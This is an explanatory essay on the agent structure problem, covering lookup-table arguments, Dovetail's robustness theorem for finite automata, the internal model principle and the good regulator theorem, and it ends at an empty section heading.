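# Non-agentic high-performance AI systems: does reliable competence require agent structure?

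## What does it mean to ask whether competence requires agent structure?

The agent structure problem is the open question of whether a system that reliably achieves particular outcomes in many different environments must be organised internally as an agent, with a model of the world, a way of planning, and a representation of what it values. The question belongs to agent foundations, a small field that looks for mathematical descriptions of goal-seeking systems. *Agent structure problem*, by the research group Dovetail, still classes the claim that this structure is necessary as a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove or refute.

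The question presupposes a difference between what a system does and how it works inside. For example, bubblesort and quicksort both sort lists, but in different ways. Bubblesort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until a pass produces no swaps. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items on one side and larger items on the other, and then sorts each side the same way. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 and agree on every other list, so nobody could tell them apart from their answers alone. *Behavior versus structure* uses this example and connects it to the standard distinction in computing between functions and algorithms. A function is a set of input-output pairs, and infinitely many algorithms implement any function that a computer can compute. Length and running time are properties of the algorithm.

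How a sorting program works inside mostly affects its speed. With an AI system, tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and the internal mechanism determines how the system responds to the rest.

### The terms of the question

A policy is anything that maps what it has observed so far to a next action, whatever goes on inside it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, but here a policy need not involve rewards or learning. An environment class is the set of possible worlds in which the policy is run and judged. Performance is how well the policy does over the whole class, by a stated measure. Regret is how far it falls short of the best achievable performance, so an optimal policy has a regret of 0. Suppose the class contains 100 mazes, five of which have no way through. The best possible policy solves 95, so a policy that solves 80 has a regret of 15.

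A system shows agent-like behaviour if an outside observer would see it reliably steer many environments towards particular outcomes. Agent structure is an internal organisation with three parts. A world model is information inside the system that predicts what the environment will do after each action. A planner generates candidate actions and compares their predicted outcomes before the system acts. A value representation ranks those outcomes, which determines which plan the system chooses.

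A car's satellite navigation has all three parts of agent structure in a simple form. It uses a map with an expected speed for each road to predict how long a route will take, and a search routine to compare routes. The "fastest" or "shortest" setting determines how it ranks them, and changing the setting can change the route without changing the map or the search routine. A card that reads "left at the church, right at the river" may take the driver along the same roads. Each line on the card is a heuristic, a rule that picks an action directly from features of the situation without comparing predicted outcomes. On an ordinary day, an observer outside the car couldn't tell which one the driver was using. But if a bridge on the route closes, the navigation system finds another way once it receives the update, whereas the card's directions no longer work.

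### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked on the forum LessWrong on 23 August 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. His post is the earliest entry in *Agent-Structure Problem*, the forum's index of writing on the subject. Garrabrant conceded at once that he had not specified the question well. He asked whether anyone could define the vague terms so that the implication was true, useful and faithful to the original idea, and he mostly expected that nobody could.

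His tentative list of ingredients for an agent-like architecture was a world model, a goal, and a search through possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He did not define any of them precisely. A world model might be anything that shares a great deal of information with the environment, and he doubted that a definition of search could be general enough to cover everything that should count as search.

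The looseness matters because a bad choice of definitions makes the implication empty. If "agent-like behaviour" means whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, the theorem is true by definition. Defining the architecture too broadly has much the same effect. One commenter proposed that a system needs information about the world, including how its own actions affect the world, the ability to use that information to choose actions, and a tendency to carry them out. A bacterium qualifies, because evolution built the information in. The commenter admitted that the resulting theorem was nearly tautological.

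A giant lookup table can behave like an agent while containing none of Garrabrant's ingredients, but something had to fill in the table. His longer conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in the process that brought the program to the observer's attention. Commenters on the post discussed the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp does no searching, though the evolution of its ancestors arguably did, and Garrabrant was inclined to let evolution count. Including these outside processes makes the conjecture easier to defend but less informative about any particular machine. If the training process may supply the missing architecture, we can no longer infer what a trained network contains from its good performance.

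### Wentworth's version

John Wentworth narrowed the question to the system's internal structure in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022). He took up a formulation for which Thomas Kwa had offered a $5,000 prize. Its premise is that a system steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small portion of their possible states. The desired conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system's size or optimising power grows. Wentworth added "robustly" to the premise after a commenter, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out the need for it. An ordinary thermostat holds a room at a set temperature, but Ruthenis had in mind one that could do so while a hostile civilisation tried to cool the room.

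A proof that competence requires agent structure would be a selection theorem. Wentworth introduced the term in 2021 for results about the kinds of agent that evolution, machine-learning training or a market will select. Here, it means a proof that any system that passes a performance test must have a certain internal feature. For example, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that a system must keep a predictive internal state to achieve low average regret on structured families of prediction tasks.

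Wentworth set strict criteria for an answer. By "search" he meant a component that accepts a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. He did not mean running through every possible action, which he called brute-force search. The component must be modular, meaning that the rest of the system interacts with it only by giving it a goal and receiving a plan. The world model must also be a distinct component that takes in observations and answers queries from the search.

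He gave no credit for proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts. That excludes Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's Good Regulator theorem (1970), which supposedly shows that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes the related criticism that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model of the environment.

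He also required a disproof to carry over to every mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, whereas a proof may use any one of them. The bar is higher for a disproof because anyone who allows sufficiently arbitrary environments can "prove" that learning is impossible, but real environments have a great deal of helpful regularity, such as physical laws that stay the same from place to place.

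Alex Flint, another commenter, objected to requiring separate components. He started with a system that builds a world model and then searches for a plan that does well according to the model. He then described a variant that starts with some plan, samples a batch of candidate world models, and scores each by how well it meets the modelling objective. The variant adjusts the plan slightly for every candidate, giving more weight to those with better scores, and repeats with a new batch. Flint argued that it eventually reaches the same plan, generally with more computation, without ever holding in memory a single model that represents its overall beliefs.

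If he is right, good performance alone does not guarantee separate components. Good performance with limited compute still might, and Flint thought a proof of this would be very interesting. The example is a weaker objection to the three-part definition than to Wentworth's modular one, because the variant still predicts outcomes with candidate models and uses the predictions to choose a plan, even though it mixes the two jobs together.

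### Altair's set-up

Alex Altair published the most explicit formulation of this question on 29 April 2024, after leading a team of six on the problem at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He called it a loose formalism. It gives the mathematical type of every object but leaves most of the objects undefined.

It starts with a loop. The environment has a state s and the policy has a memory m. At each step the environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and emits an action, and the action changes the environment's state. One full turn is:

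s_next = Φ_env(s, act(Φ_π(m, obs(s))))

The formula applies its functions from the inside out. The function obs extracts an observation from the state, Φ_π updates the policy's memory with it, act turns the new memory into an action, and Φ_env moves the environment to its next state. For simplicity, each observation and action is a single bit. The policy receives only the observation, while the performance measure applies to the environment's full state.

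The class of environments also matters, and Altair used a maze to show why. Suppose that every environment is a maze without loops, and that a policy succeeds if it ever reaches the end. The rule "keep to the left wall" then always succeeds, although it uses no map, compares no routes and would act the same way whatever the goal. A perfect score on this test is therefore no evidence of agent structure. Including mazes with loops makes the test more demanding, because a wall-follower can circle forever without reaching a target inside a detached block of walls. The rule would also do worse if the score counted steps, since it would lose steps to every dead end on the left. Any claim that competence requires agent structure is thus a claim about competence across a sufficiently varied class of environments, judged by a sufficiently demanding measure.

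With the class in place, Altair runs every policy in every environment for t steps and gives each policy a single number, perf(π, t). He then discards the policies that score below a threshold r:

POL(t, r) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r}

Lookup tables can pass this filter, since for any successful policy some table lists the same responses. Altair therefore caps the length of a policy's description at n. A full table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and with one-bit observations there are more than a billion sequences of 30 steps. A shorter policy with the same behaviour has to exploit some regularity, and Altair hopes that policies compressed in this way will also have agent structure.

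The cap n must be at least the length of a policy that really is an agent, or no good policy can pass the filter. Every policy also fails once the threshold r is high enough, because t steps of one-bit actions allow only 2^t action sequences and so only finitely many scores. Altair therefore replaced r with δ, the shortfall from ideal performance, which plays the role of regret.

The last ingredient is a score for structure, struct(π), between 0 and 1. An ideal agent scores 1 and a lookup table, presumably, 0. The theorem that Altair hoped for would say that every policy passing the test satisfies

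struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

If ε were 0.2 for some test, any policy that passed would have a structure score of at least 0.8. The inequality is trivial when ε equals 1, since every score is at least 0. It becomes informative if ε shrinks towards 0 as the test gets harder, with longer runs and a smaller permitted shortfall. (Altair's post has δ going to infinity in this limit, which must be a slip if δ is the shortfall.) Someone who knew how many parameters a machine-learning model had, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the minimum agent structure it must contain.

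Altair did not call this a conjecture, because it cannot be true or false until someone defines its terms. The undefined terms include the environment class, the performance measure and, above all, struct. A workable struct would have to give sensible scores to trained neural networks, whose organisation researchers only partly understand. Altair was also unsure whether a well-defined version would be true. He allowed that a family of policies might reach perfect performance in the limit without any agent structure. He also listed weaker results that would still be worth having, such as a proof that policies that do well contain a model of their particular environment.

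### How the answer depends on what an agent is

Some definitions of an agent make it almost trivial that competence requires agent structure. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer can apply the laws of physics to its material make-up, or assume that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. The observer can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett counts anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way as a genuine believer. The strategy works on people, on chess computers and, more modestly, on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it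 "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough.

On this view, a system is an agent if anyone can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as one, and no discovery about its internals could change that. This leaves open why the predictions succeed. An observer who has watched a system behave like an agent in a thousand situations may still be unsure what it will do in the next, especially if that situation differs from all the others. Knowing the mechanism might help there, where a longer record of past behaviour would not.

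*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that requires more than prediction. A system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left wins it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse changes direction. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe blocks it perfectly, but it fails the test because it would not adapt if someone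 widened the pipe.

The test classifies some machines in surprising ways. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat keeps working as before, so it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally does not, because it no longer learns.

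By this standard, competence without agency is common, because a trained policy can perform very well on everything it was built for and still fail to adapt when its actions have new effects. A system can also have the full three-part structure and fail the test. A route planner with a map that nobody can update has a world model, a planner and a ranking of outcomes, but it would keep sending drivers to a bridge that had closed. Other definitions require part of this structure. Richard Ngo's 2020 account of goal-directed systems, which Kenton and colleagues consider much more demanding than their own, includes planning among the required properties.

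The three-part definition leaves open whether reliable performance requires agent structure. As Dovetail points out, a proof that it does would let developers infer a minimum degree of agent structure from performance figures they already collect during training. A disproof would show that a system can be reliably competent across a wide range of environments without any agent structure. Developers would then have a reason to look for such systems if, as Dovetail argues, they are less dangerous than agents.

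## Does a giant lookup table settle the question?

A lookup table shows that competence does not require agent structure, provided the table can be any size. In principle, one could copy a policy's behaviour over a finite number of steps into a table that lists a response for each situation. The table would perform exactly as well as the policy but contain no world model, planner or value representation. This does not settle whether competence requires agent structure in systems small enough to build, or in systems that succeed in more and more situations as their environment grows.

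Suppose the policy being copied receives a 0 or a 1 at each step and runs for two steps. Whenever it acts, it has seen one of six histories: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 or 11. Someone could feed each history to the policy and record its action in a table. Looking up the history so far would then give the policy's action without running the policy. A longer run or more possible observations would add rows, but their number would stay finite.

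### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block described the best-known table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His example is set in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person for a fixed time, such as an hour, and tries to tell which is which.

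A typist can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagined a large team of programmers picking out every string that reads as a conversation in which the machine replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these strings on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that string's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block also described a smaller version, a tree that branches for every sentence the judge might type and stores only one reply to each.

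The machine replies sensibly to anything the judge could type, but Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of its replies beforehand, including any clever puns. Block compared it with a two-way radio, which also emits sensible remarks that somebody else thought up. But the machine does have the capacity to respond, because the programmers never hear the question, while the person at the other end of a radio has to hear it before answering.

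Block extended the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. An intelligent being could have eyes that pass on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures of a given size are possible, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence, and a robot with that list would act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation. The argument therefore applies to any policy with finitely many possible observations and actions.

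Philosophers disagree about what the machine proves about intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the evidence that the machine is unintelligent lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that the table is obviously unintelligent. A program that runs for an hour can pass through only a finite number of states. A diagram of every state it could reach, with the inputs that lead from one to the next, is a tree much like Block's. An automatic procedure could therefore turn an accurate computational model of Aunt Bertha's mind into the table. McDermott argues that the table might then be only an optimised version of the model, and that anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too.

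His argument has less force when the question is about agent structure, because converting a planning program into a lookup table removes the planner, whether or not it preserves mental states. For example, a publisher could run a route-finding program for every pair of towns in a country and print the results as a book. The book would give the same routes as the program, but it would contain no procedure for comparing them.

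### How large the table has to be

A lookup table needs a row for every possible history of observations. If each observation is one bit, there are 2^t possible histories of length t. A system that receives one bit a second reaches 300 steps in five minutes. The table needs 2^300 rows for histories of that length, or about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

Conversation requires far more. Block put the number of strings for an hour's test at 10^1500, on the rough assumption of 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful candidates for each. McDermott allowed the judge messages of up to 500 characters, built mostly from the 10,000 commonest words, and estimated that there are 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages at a single turn. Fifty exchanges then give a tree with more than 10^18,000 nodes. (McDermott's own total of 10^17,500 appears to be a slip in the multiplication.)

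Block did not think these numbers weakened his argument, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. He added that physics does not rule out a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, and that a table of any size could fit inside a head-sized volume there.

A single lookup table, however large, refutes a theorem about all policies. But AI developers want to know about systems they could train and run, and they couldn't do either with a table of 10^90 rows. A useful theorem therefore needs a condition that excludes giant tables, and there should be a reason for that condition besides saving the theorem.

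Some lookup tables are small enough to build easily. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 boards. A program that looked up a good move for each board would never lose. So in a small enough world, a system can be perfectly reliable without any agent structure.

### Who or what filled in the table

Garrabrant's conjecture allows for lookup tables by letting the agent-like architecture be in a table's history or in whatever drew an observer's attention to it. He included attention because of cases such as a program that outputs every possible table. Some of those tables behave like agents, but it might take an agent-like architecture to pick one out. With one-bit observations and actions, a table for ten steps has 2,046 rows and can be filled in 2^2046 ways, or about 10^616, so a table picked at random would almost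 certainly be useless.

Block's machine fits this account well, because people composed every line of it. McDermott goes further, arguing that a table written by people should not even qualify for the Turing test. If an actor sat behind the screen and improvised as Aunt Bertha, everyone would call it cheating. Suppose instead that a crowd of actors prepares a reply to every message the judge might type next, and the judge receives the one that fits. The judge is still talking to the actors, only with a delay. The crowd could work two messages ahead, then three, and eventually finish the whole tree of replies before the test begins. McDermott finds no credible point at which the judge stops talking to the actors.

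Block had raised a harder case in a footnote, where the same machine comes into existence through a cosmic accident. He considered it just as unintelligent, because its information processing would be just as elementary. Since this table has no agent in its history, Garrabrant's conjecture can cover it only through the clause that allows the agent to be whatever drew an observer's attention to this table rather than to one of the countless useless ones.

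Given enough time, a trial-and-error search would find a good table. The search fills in tables at random, runs each one in the real environment, and keeps the one with the best results. It generates candidates and ranks their outcomes, but it never predicts anything. Whether this counts as an agent-like architecture depends on how loosely one defines a world model.

### Limits on size

Altair's cap on description length applies to the system itself, not to its history. A full table for t steps of one-bit observations has 2^(t+1) − 2 rows. If the rows come in a fixed order, the table only has to store one bit of action for each. A cap of one megabyte, or 2^23 bits, allows full tables for runs of up to 22 steps. Raising the cap about a million-fold, to a terabyte, adds only 20 steps. A program that calculates its actions may not need to grow as the run gets longer.

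The cap is weaker than this suggests when the environment class is small. If neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, each environment produces exactly one history, and the table needs rows only for that history. A thousand such mazes, run for 300 steps each, require at most 300,000 rows. Almost any cap that admits a modern neural network would also admit that table. The cap excludes tables only if the environments produce far more histories than a policy of the permitted length could list. It also doesn't exclude short heuristics, such as the wall-following rule for mazes.

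Block considered a similar restriction, which Dennett had urged on him. It defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without exponential growth in the resources required. Block replied that this concedes his point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. The concession matters little for the agent structure problem, because developers know how large their systems are and can use size as evidence alongside performance.

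Block also complained that the condition is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to pass the test, a cleverly trimmed table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also only postpone it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has explained why better engineering does not overcome exponential growth. Complexity theory studies how the resources needed for a task grow with its size. If they grow polynomially with the number of steps t, for example as t^3, a task of 300 steps needs 27 million units. If they grow as 2^t, it needs 2 × 10^90. Better hardware or a different way of counting might easily change either number by a factor of ten, but the task would still be feasible in the first case and infeasible in the second.

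Aaronson used the lookup table against people who say that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. He assumed, as a generous limit, that two people might exchange 10^20 bits before one was satisfied that the other was conscious. A finite table can cover every such exchange, so a computer could pass in principle. A sceptic has to claim instead that any program that passes needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this and little hope of proving it even if it is true. Mathematicians have not even proved P ≠ NP, a precisely stated conjecture which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

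Aaronson also discussed an argument that bears more directly on internal structure. It is a reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a program that converses well without understanding anything. Many critics argued that the thought experiment misleads because it invites people to picture something as simple as a giant table. To explain how a compact, efficient program could hold the same conversation, they said, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson found this reply extremely interesting but was reluctant to conclude that efficiency determines whether a program is sentient.

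The critics' reply is a plausible but incomplete argument for agent structure. A compact program must exploit some regularity in its task, but that doesn't imply that it uses a world model and a planner. A proof would have to show that every compact program without those parts fails, and results of that kind are notoriously hard to prove.

The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is also of little use for a task of one fixed length, because any table for that task has a fixed, finite size. The difference appears only as the task gets longer. This suggests testing how a policy's performance changes as its world grows, instead of measuring it at only one size.

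### Competence that keeps growing

A theorem from Dovetail's research fellowship takes this approach. It starts with a sequence of finite environments. Each contains all the states and transitions of the one before, and its new states form a layer around the old ones. Each environment has a finite set of goals, which includes all the earlier goals. A case is one starting state paired with one goal, and C_n is the set of all cases in environment n. The performance of a policy π is its chance of success, summed over the cases:

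perf_n(π) = Σ P(π succeeds in c), over all cases c in C_n

Because this is a sum and not an average, it never falls as the environment grows. Robustness is how fast the sum grows with n. At worst, it stops growing. At best, it grows as fast as the number of cases, as it does for a policy that succeeds every time.

A high score in any one environment is not evidence of agent structure, since a large enough lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the best possible score there. The table's growth rate is more informative. In the theorem, a lookup table policy is a finite list of input-action pairs, plus one default action for every input not on the list. Each input contains the starting state, the goal and the history so far, so a finite list can include only a finite number of cases, m.

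In all other cases, no row ever matches, and the policy takes its default action d at every step. It does exactly as well there as a policy that always takes d. In the m listed cases it can score at most 1 each, so

perf_n(table) ≤ m + perf_n(always d)

Because m stays fixed as the environment grows, the table's total can't grow faster in the long run than the total for its default action alone.

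The theorem's conclusion about structure depends on the assumption that every policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states. The machine reads its input one symbol at a time, and its current state and the next symbol determine which state it moves to. Each state has an action, and the machine takes the action of the state it is in when it finishes reading.

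Suppose a policy's performance grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action. By the inequality, it can't be a lookup table policy, so it must take at least two different actions on infinitely many inputs each. If it took only one action on infinitely many inputs, a table could list the finitely many exceptions and use that action as the default, so the policy would be a lookup table policy.

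For each of these two actions, some inputs must be longer than the number of states in the machine. While reading such an input, the machine has to return to a state it has already visited, so its path to the action contains a loop. The fellowship's write-up concludes that the policy must contain at least two distinct loops, one for each action.

This is slightly too strong if it means two separate circuits, because a single circuit can serve both actions. A machine could alternate between two states with every symbol it reads, then go left if it finishes in one and right if it finishes in the other. The proof does show that the machine can reach each of at least two actions by a path with a loop in it. Such loops let a small machine respond the same way to an unlimited number of inputs because of something they share, such as ending in the same symbol.

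The theorem does not apply when the goals are so easy that always taking one action succeeds nearly everywhere, because a table with that default is then as robust as anything else. The theorem also covers only finite automata. The fellowship reports a similar result for pushdown automata, which add unlimited memory in the form of a stack, but leaves Turing machines, the standard model of general computation, to future work.

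### A three-state machine that passes the test

A small example shows how much structure the theorem guarantees. Its environments are separate worlds instead of layers of a single world, and the fellowship says a slightly altered proof gives the same result for this variant. Let environment k be a binary tree of depth k. The policy starts at the root, turns left or right k times, and finishes at one of 2^k leaves. Each goal is one path from the root to a leaf, such as "left, right, left" in the tree of depth 3.

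A policy that always goes left succeeds at exactly one goal in each tree. A policy that reads the next direction off the goal succeeds at all 2^k. A third policy has a table with the right answers for every tree up to depth 10, which takes 18,434 rows, and goes left everywhere else. Their total numbers of successes are:

| Deepest tree included | Always left | Table up to depth 10 | Reads the goal |
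|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2,046 | 2,046 |
| 11 | 11 | 2,047 | 4,094 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,056 | 2,097,150 |

The table and the goal-reading policy score the same up to depth 10. Beyond that, the table gains one success with each deeper tree, while the goal-reading policy's total roughly doubles. The inequality is useful even for a finite test like this one. To match the goal-reading policy at depth 20, a table that goes left by default would need rows for at least 2,097,130 goals. A developer who knew that a matching system was too small to hold that many rows could conclude that it was not such a table.

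The goal-reading policy needs only three internal states. Each input lists the directions in the goal, with a tick against each step the policy has already taken correctly and a cross against each it has taken wrongly. The policy starts in a waiting state and stays there while it reads marked directions. At the first unmarked direction, it moves to a "left" or "right" state. Each of these two states leads back to itself whatever the next symbol is, so the policy stays in the state it entered until the end of the string and has a separate loop for each action.

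This machine succeeds in every case, so no policy can be more robust. It has no world model, because nothing in it predicts where a turn will lead. If someone rewired the controls so that "left" sent it right, it would go the wrong way at every step and never correct itself. It also has no planner, because it never compares routes. It works like the driver's card of directions, except that it has a different card for each goal.

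The test is easy to pass because every goal states its own solution. A harder test might only mark one of the leaves and let the policy find the way there from what it observes. A policy that did well on this might need something closer to a map, but the theorem would still guarantee only loops. The fellowship accepts that loops are far from agency, but suggests that stronger assumptions about the environments might allow a proof that a robust policy contains something like a world model, a search process or a representation of values.

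## How much can simple feedback rules do?

A feedback rule measures how far things are from where they should be and acts to reduce the gap. Unlike the three-state machine, it has no list of correct moves to read. Such rules can succeed in infinitely many environments while storing only one number and using no planner.

### Cancelling an unknown push

Suppose a heating and cooling unit has to keep a room at a set temperature. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm at step t, and let u(t) be the unit's correction. Something outside, such as sunlight or a draught, also pushes the temperature by a constant amount d at every step:

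x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d

The unit can measure x but not d. Every value of d is a different environment, so the environment class is infinite.

One simple rule, u = −0.5x, removes half of the current error at each step. The room then follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d and settles at x = 2d. The error stops changing only when the correction cancels the push d, and this rule produces a correction of −d only when the error is 2d. A stronger rule, u = −kx with k above 0.5, leaves a smaller error of d/k. But the room never settles if k is 2 or more, so the lasting error is always more than half the size of the push.

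The remedy is to add a second term, −0.1s, where s is the running sum of all past values of x. With a push of d = 1 and a room that starts at the right temperature, the two rules give:

| Step | Error without the sum | Error with the sum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.37 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 10.1 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 10.0 |

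The sum keeps changing as long as there is any error, so for every d the system can only come to rest at x = 0. At that point the sum equals 10d and the second term is −d.

Measured by long-run error, the rule has a regret of 0 in every environment in the class. It never generates or compares alternatives, so it has no planner. But its running sum ends up storing the one fact that distinguishes its environment from the others, which raises the question of whether the sum is a world model.

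### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a linear controller can keep working perfectly when the system's parameters change slightly only if it has feedback from the quantity it regulates. The controller must also contain a model, in the sense of a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and targets it has to handle.

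In the example, the push is constant, so its next value equals its present value. The running sum follows the same rule when the error is zero. The controller therefore contains a copy of the rule that generates the push, and feedback moves the sum to the right level.

A different disturbance needs a different copy. If the push alternates between d and −d, the running sum leaves a permanent alternating error of about 0.65d. The rule u = −0.5x − 0.1q instead uses a memory q that flips its sign at each step before adding the latest error, q(t+1) = −q(t) + x(t). This rule removes the error completely for an alternating push of any size, but it leaves a lasting error of about 1.8d when the push is constant. A controller that has to cancel both kinds of push needs both memories.

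The condition about small changes in parameters is essential. If a sensor could measure d directly, the rule u = −0.5x − d would cancel the push without memory. But if the unit delivered only 90% of each correction, an error of about 0.22d would remain. The running sum would still bring the error to zero, because it would keep changing until the error was gone.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version of the principle for any system that moves through a finite set of states in discrete steps. It assumes that the whole system settles into perfect regulation and that the controller receives outside signals only when there is an error. It also assumes that watching the controller's states for long enough would be enough to work out the state of the outside world. Under these assumptions, each state of the outside world has its own matching controller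 state, and the two change in step.

Critics have questioned how much this version proves. *The Internal Model Principle*, which Alfred Harwood wrote as a research fellow at Dovetail, explains the theorem in plain terms. When a commenter objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion, Harwood replied that this "sounds about right". He said the theorem adds the claim that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they do their job.

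The resulting model can also be very limited. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that an observer can interpret the controller as holding beliefs about a hidden state and updating them over time. However, these updates never depend on what the controller observes, much as a correctly set clock keeps pace with the sun without observing it.

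The internal model principle is nevertheless a selection theorem, but it guarantees something less than a world model. The running sum tracks what the environment does by itself and doesn't predict what will happen after each action. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a planner.

### The good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem sounds like a broader version of the same result. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have shown that successful regulation requires making a model. They concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

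Conant and Ashby's proof covers a much simpler situation. A system is in some state, a regulator takes an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. They call the regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is zero if the same outcome occurs every time.

Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Always choosing the action with the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between actions with the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this remaining randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator always takes the same action in the same state, and they call it a model because its actions are a function of the system's states.

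In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the title and summary of the original Good Regulator paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He pointed out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model of the system.

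A constant policy can also count as a good regulator and a model, because a rule that gives every state the same action is still a function of the state. In the discussion of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a commenter imagined a city whose streets fill with rubbish unless somebody intervenes, and where intervention only sometimes works. If the regulator does nothing, the streets always fill with rubbish. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero and the regulator counts as good despite the bad result.

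Wentworth repaired the theorem in two stages. He first gave the regulator only partial information about the state and required it to maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had calculated the probability of each possible state from its information and chosen its action using only those probabilities. This describes the regulator's behaviour, but its internal workings could be quite different.

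The second stage does constrain the internal workings, because information arrives in two batches. For example, a courier reads reports about the roads in the morning, may carry only a small card out of the office, and learns the day's destination at noon. If the destination were always the same, the card would need only one route. But if any two different conclusions about the roads call for different routes to at least one possible destination, the card must distinguish between all of those conclusions for the courier to choose the best route every time. If the card also holds as little information as possible, it records exactly what the reports imply about the roads.

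Wentworth's conclusion therefore requires optimal decisions, information that must be stored for later, a penalty for storing it, and later tasks that are varied enough. The room controller has only one task, so a single number is enough. Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that the system stores information about the world, but not that it contains a planner that uses this information.

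Wentworth was unsure whether the first stage would also work for minimising entropy, because each choice affects the others. A regulator could produce a perfectly predictable outcome for each observation, but if those outcomes differed, the overall result would still be unpredictable. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) proved that the first stage does work for entropy. A mixture of two outcome distributions never has less entropy than the lower-entropy one, so a regulator gains nothing by choosing at random. Harwood stressed that his theorem, like the original, concerns behaviour and not structure. A commenter objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything and falls outside the theorem.

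In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) instead let an observer attribute the model to the agent. They start with a set of acceptable joint states of the agent and its environment that the system never leaves once it has entered. The observer treats an agent in a given internal state as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. They prove that these beliefs always update consistently, so an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model.

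This method gives a sensible answer for the room controller after it has settled. A running sum of 20 can only accompany a push of 2, so the method attributes to the controller the belief that the push is 2. But a doorstop also regulates successfully, and it has only one internal state, so its attributed beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model is trivial, and their theorem covers every successful regulator because it allows models this trivial.

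### Bacteria and robots

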